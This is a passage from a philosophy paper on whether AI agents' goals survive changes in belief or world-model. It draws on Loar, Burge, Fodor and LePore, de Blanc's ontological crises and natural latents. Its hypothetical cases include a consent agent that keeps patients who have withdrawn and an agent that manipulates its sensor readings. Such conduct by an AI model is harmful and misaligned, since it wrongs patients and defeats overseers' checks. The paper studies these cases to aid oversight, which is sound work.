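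Psychological content may include more than willing signatures. If the agent defers, it presumably takes consent to be both a willing signature and what people around it call "consent". Its realization conditions are situations in which these are the same thing, as they are in the duplicate's society. They differ in the agent's own society, and when the ethics board points this out, the agent has to give up one or the other. Which one it gives up depends on how it responds to correction. The realization conditions don't determine this, because they cover only situations in which the agent has made no mistake.

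### Is the overseer's report true?

Pitt, in *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, argues that Loar conceded too much to Burge. According to Pitt, a report of someone's belief in their own words may be natural without being literally true. Suppose Marge says that you can tell the quality of a diamond by how many faucets it has. It's natural to say that Marge believes this, but she was thinking of facets and used the wrong word, so the report is false. If Burge's reports are false in the same way, they give us no reason to believe in social content. The overseer's statement that the agent wants consent would then be convenient but false.

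The example shows that a report can sound natural without being true. But Marge already has the concept of a facet, so we can easily say what she really meant. Burge's patient has no other word for what he had in mind, and he doesn't defend himself by saying that he meant something else. A consent agent that accepts correction is more like him than like Marge.

Pitt also objects that Loar gives a single belief two contents, which may contradict each other. In Pitt's version of the story, Paul thinks that some of the animals called "cats" are really giant salamanders that look like cats. He sees one of these supposed salamanders next door and mutters something about "that cat". His aunt Lydia overhears and says that he believes there is a cat in the neighbours' yard. If her report is true, his belief has the social content that the animal is a mammal and the psychological content that it is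 an amphibian. Pitt thinks it implausible that one belief could have both contents, and adds that if people often misunderstand words, Loar's theory implies that most people have many beliefs with contradictory contents.

Loar can answer that only psychological content guides Paul's reasoning, so Paul doesn't reason from a contradiction. That defends Paul's rationality, but it doesn't explain why we should say he believes both contents. In the hospital case, both views predict that the agent will enrol the misinformed patient, and they differ only on whether it has then failed by its own standard. On Loar's view it has failed in the social sense, while on Pitt's view it may have done what it wanted.

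### Stalnaker's reply

Loar had described psychological content as how the world is according to the thinker. Robert Stalnaker objected in 1990 that facts about the thinker's surroundings already help to determine this.

The consent agent's judgement "This patient has consented" can illustrate the argument that Davies sets out. In every row of the next table, the patient has signed willingly. We can evaluate the judgement by holding its content fixed as what "consented" means in our society, or by letting the content vary, so that in each situation the judgement means whatever it would mean there.

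| Whose society? | Did the patient understand the risks? | With our meaning | With the local meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ours | yes | true | true |
| Ours | no | false | false |
| The duplicate's | yes | true | true |
| The duplicate's | no | false | true |

The column for our meaning gives the ordinary, broad content of the agent's judgement. The column for the local meaning is the same for the agent and its duplicate, and Stalnaker took Loar's realization conditions to be something of this kind. But to fill in that column, we had to know what the judgement would mean in each society. Stalnaker concluded that narrow content is derivative, because inner and outer facts together give a state its ordinary content in each situation, and we then extract the narrow content from those ordinary contents.

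Stalnaker also asked what we have to keep fixed when we imagine the same thought elsewhere. Speakers of some remote language might use the sounds of Bert's sentence to ask when the next bus leaves for the zoo. Their sentence would share no content with his, broad or narrow, so the form of a thought isn't enough to identify it. Davies answers that duplicates share their whole functional organisation, not just the form of their thoughts. Stalnaker could accept that, because his worry extends to thinkers who aren't duplicates. If two different AI models both store a state labelled "consent", we can't conclude from the label that the states have the same psychological content.

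The claim that narrow content is derivative is harder to assess. Davies replies that a thinker's surroundings may cause a conception without being part of what makes it the conception it is. Bert learned the word "arthritis" from other people, but he may now have an inner rule that picks out whatever rheumatic ailment people around him call by that name. This rule, together with his surroundings, would determine the ordinary content of his belief, so the narrow content would be more basic.

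Frank Jackson's theory of concepts supports an answer of this kind. As Balog describes Jackson's 1998 version, people associate descriptions with their concepts, such as "the clear, odourless liquid around here" with "water". The description belongs to the thinker and helps to explain what the thinker does. Facts about the actual world determine that the description refers to H2O. For the consent agent, the description might be "what people around here call consent". We could then work out the last column of the table from the description and the facts about each society, without first assuming that the judgement has an ordinary content there.

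This is a good answer if the words in the description don't depend on the thinker's surroundings, but Loar thought they always do. Balog says that Putnam and Burge had convinced Loar that no "that"-clause is free of social and external influences, and that he gave up hope of finding narrow descriptions. He later argued that even concepts of space and of physical objects refer partly by pointing to things in the thinker's surroundings. He still had to explain how an inner state could represent the world as being one way rather than another.

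### Experience as the basis of content

Loar gave his explanation in papers from 2002 and 2003, the second titled "Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content". "Phenomenal" refers to what it is like to have an experience, and "intentionality" to the mind's directedness at things. When you see a lemon, your experience seems to present an object in front of you, and it would seem to even if you were hallucinating. Loar held that this directedness is part of the experience and doesn't depend on there being a lemon.

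To separate directedness from reference, Loar imagined a duplicate of your brain kept alive in a vat. The brain has never encountered a lemon, so its thoughts don't refer to lemons. But we can coherently suppose that, from its own point of view, it perceives and thinks about things just as you do. Balog says that Loar took this to show only that the idea of narrow content makes sense, not to prove that narrow content exists.

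He then explained how thoughts get their directedness from experience. The thought "that lemon" incorporates a visual experience. The general concept of a lemon depends on past perceptions and on a disposition to recognise further lemons. Concepts such as "mother" aren't tied to any one way of perceiving things, and they are directed at the world only through their links with concepts that are tied to perception in this way. Conceptual roles help distinguish such concepts from one another, but Loar now thought roles alone were "too blank" to constitute content.

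Pitt agrees that narrow content depends on experience, but denies that sensory experience can provide all of it. He argues that a perception can't be part of a concept, just as a smell can't be part of a sound. You can think about the taste of cinnamon, but you can't think the taste itself. Sensory experience also seems unable to supply the content of mathematical and logical concepts, such as infinitesimal or entailment, and linking them to sensory concepts doesn't obviously help. He also finds a tension in Loar's theory. If a concept's content comes from the intrinsic character of an experience, its links with other concepts can at best reveal that content, not create it.

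Abstract concepts, including consent, are a serious problem for Loar. We can see a signature, but understanding a risk doesn't look or sound like anything in particular. Pitt's solution is that thinking has its own kind of experience, different from every sensory kind, and that this experience constitutes the contents of thoughts.

If the consent agent has no experiences, then on Loar's later view its concepts have no source of narrow content, so it has no psychological content. On Pitt's theory it would have none either, because it would lack the experience of thinking. Nobody knows whether any AI system has experiences, so on either theory we wouldn't know whether one had a narrow goal even if we understood every detail of how it worked. We could still use the agent's conceptual roles to predict that it would enrol the misinformed patient, but we couldn't say that these roles amounted to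 its conception of consent.

The 1988 definition doesn't have this consequence. It requires only that psychological content distinguish states by how they explain reasoning and action, and it doesn't mention experience, so the consent agent could qualify. The rest of the paper is less clear about whether experience is needed. Balog reads Loar as describing narrow content in terms of conceptual role and perhaps perceptual experience, while Pitt thinks Loar already regarded experience as its basis. Someone applying the early theory to AI systems can keep the definition and leave out Loar's appeals to how things seem from the thinker's own point of view. But those appeals were his main reason for calling the result a kind of content, so without them we again have to ask whether a role is content.

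## When beliefs change, do goal concepts change? (1986–2025)

If the inferences an agent makes with a concept fix the concept's narrow content, its goals may change as often as its beliefs do. Block's story of Bruce and Walter already pointed this way, since each boy's concept of grug changed when he learned about prices and bottles. The general argument goes:

1. Some of the inferences that a thinker makes with a concept help to fix its content.
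2. No principled line separates these inferences from the rest.
3. So all of them help to fix its content.
4. So whenever any of these inferences changes, the concept changes.

Line 3 states holism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), most arguments for holism about inferences rely on reasoning like that in the first three lines. Atomists, who think each concept gets its content independently of the others, reject line 1, and molecularists reject line 2.

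The earlier example of "tiger" and "dangerous" supports line 2. A friend who won't infer "dangerous" from "tiger" probably just lacks collateral information, meaning things people know about tigers beyond what the word means. Block compares this with a friend who won't infer "animal" from "tiger". The second case looks more like a difference in meaning, yet it is hard to say why it should differ in kind from the first. Counting only inferences that hold by definition doesn't help, because "cat" and "dog" then have the same role. Jerrold Katz's theory of meaning can separate them because it treats "feline" and "canine" as basic terms that need no definition. Block's theory can't do this, because it requires "feline" to get its narrow meaning from its role too.

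Line 2 draws on W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). Quine attacked the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of what they mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on how the world is. He argued that attempts to define "analytic" rely on notions that are just as obscure, such as sameness of meaning. He also argued that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, so we might give up any of them, including a supposed definition, to make the rest work better.

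Suppose the consent agent learns that its hospital has replaced paper forms with tablets. It starts to infer "this patient consented" from "this patient signed on the tablet". By the argument above, it now has a new concept of consent, and therefore a new goal. Its concepts of patients, hospitals and signatures have changed too, because they have inferential links with consent. Since the agent learns things like this every day, an overseer would have to conclude every day that its goal had changed.

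The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other odd consequences. If the agent judges that a patient has consented and then decides that she hasn't, it has not changed its mind about a single question, because the second judgement contains a different concept. It also can't validly draw a new conclusion, since doing so changes the meanings of the words in the premises. Two-factor theorists can reply that reference stays the same throughout, so the agent did change its mind about a single broad question. That reply may show that the broad goal persists, but the narrow goal, which was supposed to explain what the agent does, still changes.

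### How much does one new fact change?

The step from line 3 to line 4 is weaker than it looks. Yen (2017), in *Non-holistic Meaning Anatomism and the No-Principled-Basis Consideration*, illustrates this with Newton's second law, which says that force equals mass times acceleration. Both quantities determine the force, but if you double one and halve the other, the force stays the same. Similarly, every inference might help determine a concept's content even though many changes to the inferences leave that content unchanged.

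Someone who thinks that a concept's content is its whole role can't give this reply, because any change in the role would then change the content. But Block also thinks that a role determines a function from contexts to references. Learning about tablets could change the role "consent" plays for the agent without changing that function.

Language models let researchers measure a related kind of change. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, start from the idea that we can represent a word's meaning by the words that occur near it. In their toy example, "dog" occurs 50 times near "paws" and 77 times near "bark", while "cat" occurs 48 times near "paws" but only 4 times near "bark". Each word's counts give its position in a space. Neural networks learn the numbers instead of counting, but a word's position still depends on its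 relations to other words, so these models are holistic.

Grindrod and colleagues distinguish absolute instability, which is change in words' positions, from differential instability, which is change in the distances between them. If every word moved the same way by the same amount, all the positions would change, but "cat" would be as close to "dog" as before. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication. They built two small language models from growing collections of text and observed how the models changed. A word's resistance to change was roughly proportional to how frequently and consistently it was used in the texts. They conclude that meanings in such models can develop without the wholesale change that critics of holism feared.

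If the consent agent's concepts behave like this, one fact about tablets should hardly affect a concept that the agent uses in every case. But the result concerns small models built from more and more text. An overseer is more likely to ask about a large model that developers have trained further on a particular task, and the paper notes that the extra training of chatbots departs from the approach it studies. Such training can also repeat one lesson thousands of times. If frequent and consistent use keeps a concept stable, it could presumably also change one.

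### Does the lack of a line mean that everything counts?

Fodor and LePore argued against conceptual role semantics itself from the difficulty of deciding which inferences belong to a concept's role. Their dilemma uses the example we met earlier, of someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous but that cows and brown things in general are not. If all inferences belong to a concept's role, then the role of "brown cow" includes the inference to "dangerous", which seems to come from neither "brown" nor "cow", so roles don't combine as meanings do. If only analytic inferences belong, roles do combine, because "brown cow" gets the inference to "animal" from "cow". But this requires a distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences, which most philosophers at the time thought Quine had discredited. So we have to give up conceptual role semantics, the principle that meanings combine, or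 Quine's conclusion. Boghossian, in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, quotes their verdict that if Quine is right, conceptual role semantics is false.

Fodor and LePore thought the argument for holism was bad. It moves from the lack of a principled difference between two groups of inferences to the conclusion that the groups are alike. Slippery-slope arguments of this kind can lead from truths to falsehoods. For example, there is no sharp line between short people and tall people, but it doesn't follow that everyone is tall. Fodor and LePore add that the argument fails however the dispute about Quine is resolved. If there is a principled distinction, line 2 of the argument is false. If there isn't, their dilemma shows that line 1 is false.

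Defenders of molecularism make the same point about sharp lines, but it doesn't answer the dilemma, because Fodor and LePore claimed that no inferences were analytic, not that the analytic/synthetic distinction was vague. Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, replies that nobody who believes in definite meanings can accept their claim. If words have definite meanings, there must be a fact about whether two expressions mean the same. If "vixen" and "female fox" do, the inference from "this is a vixen" to "this is a female fox" holds because of meaning alone.

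Boghossian also distinguishes an inference being constitutive of a concept from its being valid, which Fodor and LePore conflate. An inference is constitutive of a concept if a thinker must be prepared to make it in order to have the concept. The thinker must then treat the inference as valid, but it doesn't have to be valid. For example, a theory could hold that nobody means what we do by "rattling" unless they are prepared to infer "dangerous", although many rattling things are harmless. An earlier section left open whether the consent agent's step from "signed willingly" to "consented" is part of its concept or a mistake, and on Boghossian's account it could be both.

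Block objected that narrow contents have no truth conditions, so no inference could be analytic because of narrow content. Boghossian answered that the same argument applies if we replace truth with another standard, such as being entitled to assert something. The distinction between constitutive and analytic inferences matters more here, because it lets us ask which inferences a goal depends on without first deciding which are correct.

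We still need a reason for choosing some inferences over others. Molecularists often point out that "bachelor" keeps its meaning when we stop inferring "frustrated" from it, but not when we stop inferring "unmarried". Yen replies that the link with "frustrated" may still help determine the meaning, because dropping it might also have changed other inferences whose effects cancelled it out. Similarly, force can stay the same when mass changes, even though mass helps determine force. So Yen thinks molecularists need a principle for dividing the inferences, even if Fodor and LePore never proved that there couldn't be one.

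### Choosing the inferences that matter

Christopher Peacocke proposed a principle of this kind in *A Study of Concepts* (1992). On his view, we can say what a concept is by stating what a thinker must do to possess it. To possess the concept "and", a thinker must find it compelling to move from "A and B" to "A", from "A and B" to "B", and from "A" together with "B" to "A and B". The thinker must find these steps compelling without support from other beliefs. The step from "signed on the tablet" to "consented" fails this test, because the agent takes it only after learning how the hospital collects signatures.

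In *A Case for Semantic Localism* (1995), Michael Devitt proposes that an inference helps to constitute a word's meaning only if it helps to determine what the word refers to. He is replying to Fodor and LePore, who had said it was hard to imagine what could distinguish constitutive inferences from others. According to Yen, Devitt bases the principle on our use of meanings to explain people's behaviour and to learn about the world from what they say. Devitt rejects two-factor theories, so defenders of narrow content have to adapt his principle. They could say that an inference is constitutive if it helps to determine what the concept would refer to in each context.

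With these principles in mind, we might propose three constitutive inferences for the consent agent's concept:

- From "this patient consents to the trial", infer "this patient agreed to it before enrolment".
- From "this patient has withdrawn their agreement", infer "this patient no longer consents".
- From "this patient agreed under threat", infer "this patient does not consent".

The list leaves out the rule against enrolling people who don't consent, because that rule is part of the agent's goal, and a system with the opposite goal could have the same concept. The list also leaves out the inference that someone who signed willingly has consented. The agent and the doctor on the ethics board therefore share a concept, although they disagree about the patient who misunderstood the risks, and the board can correct the agent without changing its goal. If we added that inference, the agent's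 concept would differ from the doctor's, and the board's correction would replace the agent's goal. Peacocke's test might favour adding it, if the agent finds it compelling without further support. So even people who accept molecularism could disagree about whether the agent kept its goal.

We can test the list on three changes:

| Change | Holism | The three inferences | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
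| It learns that the hospital uses tablets | new concept | same concept | accepts signatures on tablets |
| It adopts a theory on which any strong influence on a choice is a threat | new concept | apparently the same concept | enrols almost nobody |
| It stops inferring that withdrawal ends consent | new concept | new concept | keeps patients who have withdrawn |

The list handles the first change well, because it lets us say that the agent has learned something about its hospital without concluding that it has a new goal.

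The new theory of agency is a harder case. Suppose the agent comes to regard each choice as the product of the influences on a person, and counts a doctor's encouragement or a relative's advice as a threat. It still makes the same three inferences, but it now thinks that nearly everyone agreed under threat, so it turns them away. If we look only at the list, we'll say that the goal hasn't changed. To say otherwise, we would have to add the inferences that constitute "threat", and then perhaps those for "influence" and "choice". Each addition catches more changes but brings the list closer to including every inference, as holism does.

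The list gives a useful result for the third change. Suppose developers train the agent on old records in which patients stayed in trials after asking to leave, and it stops inferring that withdrawal ends consent. An overseer should want to know this, and under molecularism the agent has lost the concept of consent. Segal, who doubts that Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis, would probably agree. Burge would say that the agent may still have the concept but has acquired a false belief about it. The molecularist therefore needs to show that nobody could have the concept while rejecting the inference.

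### Competent speakers who reject the inference

Timothy Williamson argued in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that hardly any inference passes that test. *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* describes his target as the view that someone understands a supposedly analytic sentence if and only if they assent to it. Williamson imagined two native English speakers who don't accept "Every vixen is a vixen", a sentence that seems impossible to reject.

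Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" can be true only if there is at least one F. He has come to believe a conspiracy theory that foxes don't exist, so he thinks that there are no vixens and that the sentence is false. Stephen has a theory about vague words. He believes some ancestors of modern foxes were borderline cases of vixens, and that a sentence about a borderline case is neither true nor false. On his theory of "every", this prevents the whole sentence from being true.

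Both theories may be wrong, but neither man seems to misunderstand "every" or "vixen". They learned the words in the usual way, use them as the rest of us do in almost every conversation, and can explain exactly where they disagree with us. Williamson thinks that unusual views on one point can be offset by ordinary views on others. If so, no particular inference is necessary for understanding a word.

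The consent agent could be like Peter. It might develop a theory that real consent is permanent, so anyone who backs out never consented. It would then no longer accept that withdrawal ends consent, because on its theory there was no consent to end. But it would still remove every patient who asks to leave, and it could discuss its theory with the ethics board. Our list implies that it has lost the concept, just like the agent that keeps such patients in the trial. That seems wrong, and it would lead an overseer to treat a harmless theory and a dangerous change alike.

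One reply is that Peter and Stephen still have a disposition to accept the sentence, even though their theories override it, and that this disposition may be what understanding requires. Williamson answers that someone who lived with such a theory for long enough might lose the disposition and still understand the words. This seems at least as likely for an AI system, because developers can train away a disposition without changing most of the system's other uses of a word.

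Another reply weakens the strict link, which *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* treats as only one way of developing the idea that understanding involves knowledge. A molecularist might require an agent to have most of the inferences on a list, but no particular one. The agent with the theory of permanent consent would then keep the concept, but so would the agent that keeps patients who have withdrawn, since it too has lost only one inference. We can distinguish these agents only by what each does when a patient asks to leave.

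*How to Use a Concept You Reject* separates two uses of a concept. We use a concept directly when we describe the world with it, and we use it to specify content when we report what someone thinks or says. An inference might be necessary for the first use but not the second. The standard example is an insulting word for Germans that nobody should apply to someone unless they are prepared to infer that the person is cruel. We refuse to describe anyone with such a word, but we understand what people mean when they do.

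This distinction suggests caution when testing AI systems. The agent that has stopped treating withdrawal as the end of consent might still explain perfectly what the ethics board means by "consent". Its answers would show that it can use the board's concept to specify what the board thinks, but not that it uses that concept when deciding whom to keep in the trial.

Williamson explains what Peter and Stephen share with the rest of us by their place in a community of speakers. A defender of narrow content can't use this explanation, since a duplicate of either man might belong to a different community.

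### Moving a goal into a new model of the world

The new theory of agency changed many of the agent's concepts at once. Researchers in AI safety have studied an extreme version of this, in which an agent replaces its whole model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the resulting problem. An ontology here is an agent's model of its environment, including the states the environment can be in. Suppose programmers give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer be well defined.

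The programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which don't depend on its ontology. De Blanc rejects this because we care about the agent's effects on its environment, and an agent with a goal about readings may manipulate the readings instead.

De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. Let U be a utility function, which assigns a value to every state in the old ontology O₀. If φ is a map from states in the new ontology O₁ to states in O₀, we can value a new state s by translating it and looking up the value of the result:

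U₁(s) = U(φ(s))

The map can also divide a new state among several old ones by probability, in which case we average their values. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as accurately as possible. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get about what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

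The paper tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program searched for the best maps from random starting points and got stuck at several different solutions. De Blanc reports the best of ten runs. The first row of the table gives the translated goal. The second shows how the same map would translate a goal de Blanc doesn't consider, standing on the third of the four squares.

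| Value of each new square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old goal: the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Old goal: the third square | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over as expected, partly because the agent can see when it is there. The other goal becomes standing on the fourth square, with half credit for the middle one. Nothing in the original goal settles whether that is right. If we translate the middle square into the old model and back, the result gives that square a probability of only about 28 per cent.

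De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. The structure consists of how actions lead to states and which readings those states produce, so it is a kind of conceptual role. The two reservoir agents would get the same translation, which would not mention H2O or XYZ. The method also shows how a holist might keep track of a goal, since it looks for the best match between the two models as wholes. But de Blanc describes it as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models and covers only those with a finite number of states. Programmers would also build it in, so it doesn't predict what a trained system would do with its goal if its model of the world changed.

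### When a variable is bound to carry over

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept in one model is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The agents may explain these observations with different latent variables, which are quantities they infer but don't observe. We can also think of Alice and Bob as the same agent before and after it replaces its model.

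A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from either observation alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both. We can estimate it accurately from any sizeable portion of the gas. Once we know it, knowing the detailed state of one portion gives us almost no information about that of another portion some distance away.

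Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is natural, she can calculate it from any latent variables Bob uses that also meet the mediation condition. Everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's variables. Either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine Alice's variable, so it is something they have in common, and Bob's variables must contain it.

They also prove the converse. Suppose Alice's variable meets the mediation condition, and she wants a guarantee that covers every variable Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ or X₂, because each trivially meets the mediation condition. So Alice must be able to work out her variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

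Both results allow for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. Seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about this.

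For the reservoir agent, let X₁ be a day of sonar readings and X₂ a day of readings from a float gauge. If the instruments work well, we can infer the water level from either set, and once we know the level, the remaining errors in one set don't help us predict those in the other. The level is then approximately a natural latent. Suppose the agent adopted a new theory of rivers that never mentions levels. If the theory made the same predictions about both instruments and explained why they agree, the agent could still calculate the level from it.

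Consent is less likely to have this guarantee. Let X₁ be the signed forms and X₂ a record of what patients say about the risks. A patient consents only if she understands the risks and agrees willingly. The form can show her agreement and her account can show her understanding, but neither can show both, so the redundancy condition fails. Some other pair of observations might satisfy it, and a variable that isn't natural may still carry over in a particular case, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee this to an overseer.

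The theorem also assumes that the old and new models agree about the observations. But a new model is often better because it predicts something differently, and then the guarantee applies only to the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly. The theorem implies that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

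Even where the guarantee holds, it is about a variable in a model of the world. We can't infer from it what the agent wants, just as we can't from Field's probabilities. Suppose the reservoir agent gets a new model from which it can calculate the level perfectly, but the update connects its goal only to the float gauge. If the float jams at nine tenths, the agent may keep the inlet open even though its model implies that the dam is overflowing.

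## The role of a goal in choice and planning (2001–2018)

As we saw with Field's probabilities, the reservoir agent's beliefs don't show whether it wants the reservoir full or empty. So an account of its goal has to explain what makes an inner state a goal rather than a belief, and what makes it the goal of having a full reservoir rather than some other goal.

Harman's version of conceptual role semantics included action from the start. In the paper that the University of Hong Kong excerpts, a concept's role includes its part in practical reasoning, which leads to action. For example, part of what makes a concept the concept of danger is how it affects what a thinker does. This concerns the second question more than the first, because "That ice is dangerous" is still a belief, and it may lead a thrill-seeker to walk onto the ice.

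A state's motivational role is the part of its conceptual role that consists in driving planning, choice and action. Philosophers often explain what makes a state a goal with the metaphor of "direction of fit", which Chrisman describes in *Conceptual Role Accounts of Meaning in Metaethics*. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to get the world to fit them. If a reservoir is half empty, an agent that believes it is full should change the belief, and an agent that wants it full should open the inlet.

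In 2017, Sebastian Köhler replaced the metaphor with a causal account. According to Brown's *Conceptual Role Expressivism and Defective Concepts*, Köhler counts a state as representational if its role includes sensory inputs but no direct link to action, and as desire-like if its role includes a direct link to action but no sensory inputs. This test distinguishes a thermostat's reading from its setting, but AI agents often get their goals by reading instructions, which are inputs. We could amend the test by asking which inputs would remove the state. If a gauge shows that a reservoir is half full, an agent should lose the belief that the reservoir is full but keep the goal of filling it.

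### Describing consent and planning around it

The consent agent's goal, "enrol only those who consent", licenses practical inferences such as these:

- From "this patient has not consented", form the intention not to enrol them.
- From "this patient has withdrawn", form the intention to remove them from the trial.
- From "it is unclear whether this patient consented", form the intention to find out before enrolling them.
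- From "the first schedule would enrol people who have not consented and the second would not", prefer the second.

The list has no step from "this patient consents" to an intention to enrol them. The word "only" makes the goal a restriction, which an agent could satisfy by enrolling nobody. The agent recruits patients because it also has the goal of filling the trial. Together, the two goals lead to further plans, such as asking a patient on Monday so that enrolment can go ahead on Tuesday.

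Suppose the hospital also has a records system that uses CONSENT only to describe, when it labels files and answers questions about them. It makes the three inferences proposed earlier for the agent's concept of consent.

| What both systems learn | Records system | Consent agent |
|---|---|---|
| A patient has withdrawn | relabels the file | removes the patient from the trial |
| A signature is unreadable | labels the file "unknown" | phones the patient before enrolling them |
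| A faster schedule would skip the consent interviews | predicts more files without consent | rejects the schedule |

The two systems may represent consent equally well, but only one uses it in choosing what to do. A system can also plan around consent without respecting it. If its goal were to enrol only people who had *not* consented, it would still phone the patient with the unreadable signature to find out whether the patient had consented. A system that understands consent perfectly could therefore respect it, ignore it or work against it.

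### Wedgwood's rule

Moral words seem to be more closely connected with action. Chrisman points out that thinking an action is wrong gives you some justification for not doing it, while nothing follows about what you are justified in doing from thinking it is frequent. In *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms*, Wedgwood (2001) proposed that a moral term's meaning is its role in practical reasoning, and that this role is enough to determine which property or relation, if any, the term stands for. If that is right, this role answers both of our questions.

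Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, sets out the rule for one of Wedgwood's examples, the concept of one action being a better thing for me to do, all things considered, than another. If B(x, y) is the thought that x is better than y in this sense, the rule is:

Accepting B(x, y) commits me to intending to do x rather than y, if I do either.

Accepting a thought "commits" an agent to an intention if, when it is rational for the agent to accept the thought, it is also rational for the agent to have the intention, at least if the question arises. Suppose the consent agent accepts that waiting for a signature is better than enrolling the patient now. The agent would then be irrational to intend to enrol the patient now rather than wait.

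This doesn't guarantee that the agent will wait. Chrisman distinguishes the claim that moral thoughts tend to cause action from the claim that they commit a thinker to it, and Wedgwood's rule concerns commitment. Wedgwood does require anyone who has the concept to be disposed to follow the rule, so an agent that never followed it wouldn't have the concept. But an agent that usually follows it could still enrol this patient.

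In *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse*, Väyrynen (2022) argues that the meanings of words like "ought" and "good" include no practical commitment. A teacher can say "I ought to finish grading" and add, without confusion, that they don't intend to. A company's head of legal can tell the chief executive that they have to report a liability but could decide to conceal it. Iago, the villain of *Othello*, sincerely calls his conduct demonic and likes it for that reason. In the first two cases, the speaker is stating what follows from some standard, such as the duties of a job or the law. Almost any standard will do, however trivial.

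Väyrynen allows that people may have concepts with an essential practical role, and denies only that our words always express them. So the objection defeats Wedgwood's proposal as a theory of what "ought" means in English, but the proposal may still be true of a concept that we sometimes use the word to express. With an AI system, the words are often the first evidence we have. If the consent agent prints "I ought to wait for a signature", it may only be reporting the hospital's rules, as the records system could. Checking for a phrase like "according to the rules" won't tell us whether it is, because people also use such phrases when they intend to act on the rules. A doorman who tells you that according to the club's rules you can't wear sneakers is also enforcing that rule.

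### From role to reference

Wedgwood still has to explain how the rule determines what the concept refers to. He extends one of Peacocke's methods, which assigns a concept the reference that makes its characteristic inferences preserve truth. For example, the inferences Peacocke lists for "and" all preserve truth only if "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are true.

Since intentions aren't true or false, Wedgwood uses a broader notion of correctness that applies to intentions as well as beliefs. The reference of B must make the rule meet two conditions:

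- Validity: if the thought B(x, y) is correct, then intending to do x rather than y is the only correct choice between them.
- Completeness: intending to do x rather than y is correct only if the thought B(x, y) is correct.

It follows that B(x, y) is true if and only if it is correct to prefer doing x to doing y and a mistake to prefer y to x. Wedgwood identifies this relation as x being a better thing to do than y. The derivation does not use the thinker's own criteria for judging actions. If waiting for a signature is the correct choice, "enrolling now is better" is false, even when the agent thinking it has always ranked plans by speed.

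This is surprising after Twin Earth, where the reservoir agents had the same inner role but goals about different liquids. But Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons's variation on that story, "Moral Twin Earth", suggests that moral concepts don't behave like "water". In Sinclair's version, a property to do with the consequences of actions mostly causes our thoughts about rightness, while a property to do with duties causes the corresponding thoughts in our duplicates on the other planet. If "right" worked like "water", an Earth-dweller who called an action right and a duplicate who denied it could both be speaking the truth, about different properties, yet they seem to disagree. Sinclair concludes that the content of moral concepts is in the head, so a theory of them should include only narrow roles. These must include links to desire-like states, because links between beliefs alone wouldn't explain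 why moral judgements bear on action.

I don't think the appearance of disagreement shows that the twins' concepts have the same content. Sinclair explains the appearance by saying that one twin is for the action and the other is against it, but two people can be opposed in this way even if their words stand for different properties.

Sinclair accepts the kind of role Wedgwood describes but denies that it makes a concept refer to a "robust" property, meaning a genuine constituent of the world. Either the narrow role alone determines what the concept stands for, or something else helps. If the role alone does, there is no reason to expect that to be a robust property, because a thinker can follow Wedgwood's rule without being sensitive to any feature of the world. (Laura and François Schroeter had made this point in 2003.) If something else helps, it might be the concept's links with the surroundings,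 but Moral Twin Earth was supposed to rule those out. It might instead be something outside the theory of concepts, but then two concepts could have the same rule while only one referred to a robust property, which Sinclair finds implausible.

Two-factor theorists accept something similar about "water", but they explain the difference in reference by the surroundings, an explanation Sinclair has ruled out for moral concepts. Sinclair prefers to compare "better" with "not", which has a definite role in reasoning although nobody expects it to name a thing in the world. We can still say, trivially, that "better" applies to whatever is better. The result is a form of non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are more like desires than descriptions.

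### Four speakers with one role

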